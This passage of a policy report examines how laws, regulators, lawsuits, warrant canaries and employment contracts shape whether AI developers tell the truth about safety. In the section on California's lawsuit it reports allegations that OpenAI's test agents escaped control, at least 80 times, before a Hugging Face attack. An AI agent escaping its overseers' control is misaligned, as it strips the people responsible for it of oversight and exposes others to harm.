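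Illinois SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, which could matter more than a higher fine because a developer has little to fear from any fine if nobody examines its records. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage their risks while giving public bodies the power to check, and argues that California still needs to strengthen the checking.

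The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission more direct powers over developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information, and it can require access to a model to test it. A developer that refuses to answer, or that intentionally or negligently gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because negligence is enough, a developer that gives a wrong answer is unlikely to avoid a fine by saying it did not check. The Commission's AI Office had these powers when it wrote in August 2026 to the companies that had published no detailed training summary.

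### What companies tell investors

Under US securities law, a company that sells shares can be liable if it knowingly or recklessly misstates a fact that matters to investors. It can also be liable for omitting a fact if the omission makes its statement misleading. The standard is stricter for the registration document that a company files before it goes public, as Anthropic did on 26 October 2026. If that document misstates an important fact, investors can recover losses from the company even if the error was unintentional.

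US securities law gives a listed company considerable protection if a forecast or plan turns out wrong, provided that the company labelled the statement as a prediction and gave meaningful warnings. This protection does not cover statements about past facts or statements made in an initial public offering. A false attestation therefore generally carries more risk for a listed company under securities law than a broken commitment does.

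Listed companies must also disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and they must not delay that decision unreasonably. An attack that embarrasses a developer without affecting its finances may not count as material.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive claims in any industry. Brinsa (2026) explains in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. For example, a developer that sold agents as running in "isolated" environments could not rely on tests it ran only after someone complained.

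The FTC generally cannot fine a company for its first deceptive claim. It usually obtains an order against the practice and can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Some rules allow fines for a first violation, including the rule against impersonating businesses or government bodies. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026) gives a maximum of $53,088 per violation of that rule, but a misleading system card would not break it.

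The FTC's inquiry into AI developers began in the summer of 2026, and the agency confirmed it on 30 September. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, on 14 October. Each is 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By 4 November it had taken no formal action against either company and had given no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación* (2026).

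Answers to these demands may be better attestations than blog posts, even if the FTC never brings a case. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about something important is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, so the person who signs the answer has more to lose than a communications team does.

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR. If the FTC demands METR's files, it might see evidence a developer removed from the public version of a review. But if developers and outside evaluators expect a regulator to read their exchanges, developers may share less and evaluators may put fewer doubts in writing.

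### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight". It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

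A court can test this claim against records, because it concerns what OpenAI was doing at a particular time. OpenAI's logs should record what its monitors flagged, when they flagged it and whether anyone looked at it. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports.

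The case also shows how slowly compulsion can work. California had served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the state's complaint that the company sent "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. The Attorney General's office also claims that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those cases. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively. A subpoena entitles the state to an answer, but if the parties dispute whether that answer is complete, a judge has to decide.

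### What a lie costs

A developer with $500 million in yearly revenue is at the threshold for SB 53's fines. Its daily revenue is

$500,000,000 / 365 ≈ $1.4 million

so the largest fine for one violation equals about 17 and a half hours of revenue. For a developer with $50 billion a year, it equals about ten and a half minutes. The European maximum of 3% equals about 11 days of revenue for a company of either size. (The €15 million minimum might raise it slightly for the smaller one.)

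Revenue is not profit, and a fine is only part of what a lie can cost. Suppose the smaller developer wins a $10 million contract by falsely stating that it tested a model for biological risks. If the truth comes out, these invented costs follow:

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| SB 53 fine | $1 million |
| Refund to the customer | $10 million |
| Lawyers and staff time | $5 million |
| Other customers who leave | $30 million |
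| Total | $46 million |

The lie makes financial sense if the gain exceeds the expected cost:

gain > P(discovery) × total cost

If the fine were the only cost, the developer would come out $9 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught. When all the costs are included, lying loses money on average once the chance of discovery exceeds 10/46, or about 22%. Restoring the $10 million fine from the earlier version of SB 53 would lower this threshold only to 18%. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the expected cost is less than $3 million even with the higher fine. Better records and more inspections would therefore do more to deter lying in this example than a tenfold increase in the fine.

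Several other consequences are hard to quantify. A court could order the developer to change how it tests models, which might delay a release. California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices in dispute. A lawsuit can also expose internal documents unrelated to the original lie.

A developer might also be fined more than once for the same false statement. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations when a company repeats a false sentence in ten documents. California's unfair competition law, which covers a much wider range of business statements, allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one false sentence separately for each of 10,000 customers, the maximum would be $25 million. Sokhansanj expects the state to use this law to enforce AB 2013, which has no penalties of its own, so false training data summaries could also lead to fines.

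### Laws that compel disclosure

A law that makes every developer answer the same question about its past prevents those with something to hide from staying silent. The answers are informative if false ones carry serious penalties and the law does not accept answers as vague as OpenAI's under AB 2013.

xAI has challenged AB 2013 on three grounds:

- **Trade secrets.** The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and trade secrets can count as property. xAI argues that publishing details of its datasets would destroy the value of its secrets.
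- **Compelled speech.** xAI argues that the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment.
- **Vagueness.** xAI argues that the law does not give enough detail on how to comply.

Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a high-level summary would reveal much, because a company can disclose that it filters its data without describing the filter. The strongest version of xAI's property claim is that the law is an outright seizure. Hattingh finds this version especially weak and knows of no one who has won a trade secrets claim on that basis.

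Under the more conventional version, a court weighs the harm to xAI, the public interest and what the company could reasonably have expected. xAI's best point here is that the law reaches back to systems released since 2022. A company can avoid future duties by leaving California, but it can't withdraw a model it released three years ago. Hattingh replies that AI regulation was just beginning when xAI built its datasets, so the company had no good reason to expect permanent secrecy. He also concedes that disclosure to a regulator might serve some of the public interest.

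Courts generally allow the government to require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures from businesses. In its speech claim, xAI seeks to limit this principle to advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj warns that a ruling for xAI on this point would also threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and many financial, environmental and health disclosures.

In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued, without finally deciding whether the law is constitutional. California may find the law easiest to defend if it accepts summaries as thin as OpenAI's, because these reveal no trade secrets, but readers would learn little from them.

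### Orders that forbid disclosure

A government can also order a company to keep quiet. In the United States, the FBI can use a national security letter to demand certain customer records and forbid the company to mention the letter, and a court can seal a warrant. A developer under such an order can't give a full account of what happened, and its silence looks the same as that of a developer with nothing to report.

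Some internet companies try to get around gag orders with a warrant canary, a regularly renewed statement that they have received no secret order. If an order arrives, the company stops renewing the statement and leaves readers to infer why. The idea relies on American courts, which let the government forbid some speech but are much more reluctant to let it force anyone to lie.

Warrant canaries have a mixed record. Riseup, an email provider for activists, failed to renew its canary in late 2016. In February 2017 it confirmed that it had received two sealed FBI warrants with orders not to disclose them. The warrants concerned suspected extortionists, but many users had feared something much broader. Reddit included a canary in its transparency report for 2014 but not in the next one, and its chief executive said only that he had been advised not to comment. A group of digital rights organisations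 set up a site to monitor canaries in 2015 and closed it the following year, partly because changes were so hard to interpret.

The law is also unsettled. A judge might treat deliberately dropping a canary as equivalent to announcing the order. Australia has banned statements about whether certain warrants against journalists exist. In the United States, companies may report the number of national security orders in bands such as 0 to 499. A company with no orders and one with 400 publish the same figure, so the report has a reliability ratio of 1 and doesn't help readers tell whether there were any orders.

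Even a lawful canary is difficult to read. Suppose a developer renews one every month:

- If it has received no order, it forgets to renew 2% of the time.
- If it has received one, it lets the canary lapse 90% of the time.
- The chance of an order in any given month is 0.5%.

A missed renewal is 45 times as likely after an order as without one (90% versus 2%). It therefore raises the probability of an order from 0.5% to about 18%, so forgetfulness is still the more probable explanation. If the developer cut its rate of forgetting from 2% to 0.1%, a missed renewal would raise that probability to 82%. A company could manage this with calendar reminders and two responsible employees. It shouldn't have a program renew the statement automatically, because the program would keep renewing it after an order arrived.

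An AI developer could publish a canary such as "no government has secretly ordered us to change this model or hand over its weights". If the canary is very specific, its lapse would reveal the content of an order, which a court is more likely to treat as disclosure. A broad canary might lapse over a routine request for one customer's chats and be useless from then on. Giving each canary a start and end date would reduce this problem, because an order in March would not prevent a true statement about April.

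### Pressure on a promise

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic concerned promises about future use of Anthropic's model Claude. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose and set a deadline of 27 February 2026.

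Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which also restricts defence contractors' use of its products. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law.

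The contract alone was worth up to 200 times SB 53's largest fine for a single violation, so a developer can lose far more money by keeping a promise than the state would fine it for lying.

A developer that removes a limit under this kind of pressure can still truthfully state whether the limit applied last year. The periodic attestations described earlier would work here too, for example "from 1 January to 31 March, none of our government contracts permitted mass surveillance". But if the developer gave in and stopped publishing that sentence, secrecy rules might prevent it from explaining why, and readers would face the same difficulty as with a warrant canary.

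People can also make promises under pressure. Executives signed the White House Accord at a meeting with the president, whose government buys from their companies and can investigate them, so their signatures are weaker evidence of their intentions than a promise nobody asked for. The signatures are still some evidence, because other executives at the meeting did not sign.

It is often unclear whether a government is applying pressure or enforcing the law. When Anthropic applied to list its shares, it warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. To Curi, the FTC's demand for testimony the same day appeared to confirm this. But the FTC had already demanded documents from OpenAI too, and it said that people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify, so the inquiry is weak evidence of retaliation.

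### Contracts that silence staff

A developer can also make its account harder to contradict by giving people a financial reason not to criticise it. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and the agreement barred those who signed from mentioning that it existed. After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by the terms and that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not enforce the terms.

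Such contracts make silence uninformative. Suppose 20 former employees would know if a system card contained a false claim, and each has a 10% chance of saying so publicly. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent about a false claim is

0.9^20 ≈ 12%

If the claim is true, they have nothing to contradict, so their silence is about eight times as likely as it would be if the claim were false (100% divided by 12%). That makes silence decent evidence for the claim. If contracts stop 18 of the 20 from speaking, the chance of silence about a false claim rises to 81%, and the ratio falls to about 1.2. An outsider who doesn't know about the contracts would still take the silence as good evidence.

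SB 53 now bans some of these contracts. A developer may not prevent employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and may not punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

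The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to journalists or outside evaluators. It might therefore not cover the two former OpenAI employees who believed they had lost their jobs for communicating with evaluators, although other California laws could still help them. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, and contractors often prepare training data and run tests.

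Former employees can partly restore the value of their silence as evidence by stating publicly that no such agreement binds them. If 15 of the 20 did so, outsiders would know whose silence to count and whom to ask about the other five. A developer could also publish its standard exit agreement and attest that it has released everyone who signed an earlier version. That attestation would be unusually easy to refute, because any former employee whose contract contradicted it could give the contract to the Attorney General.
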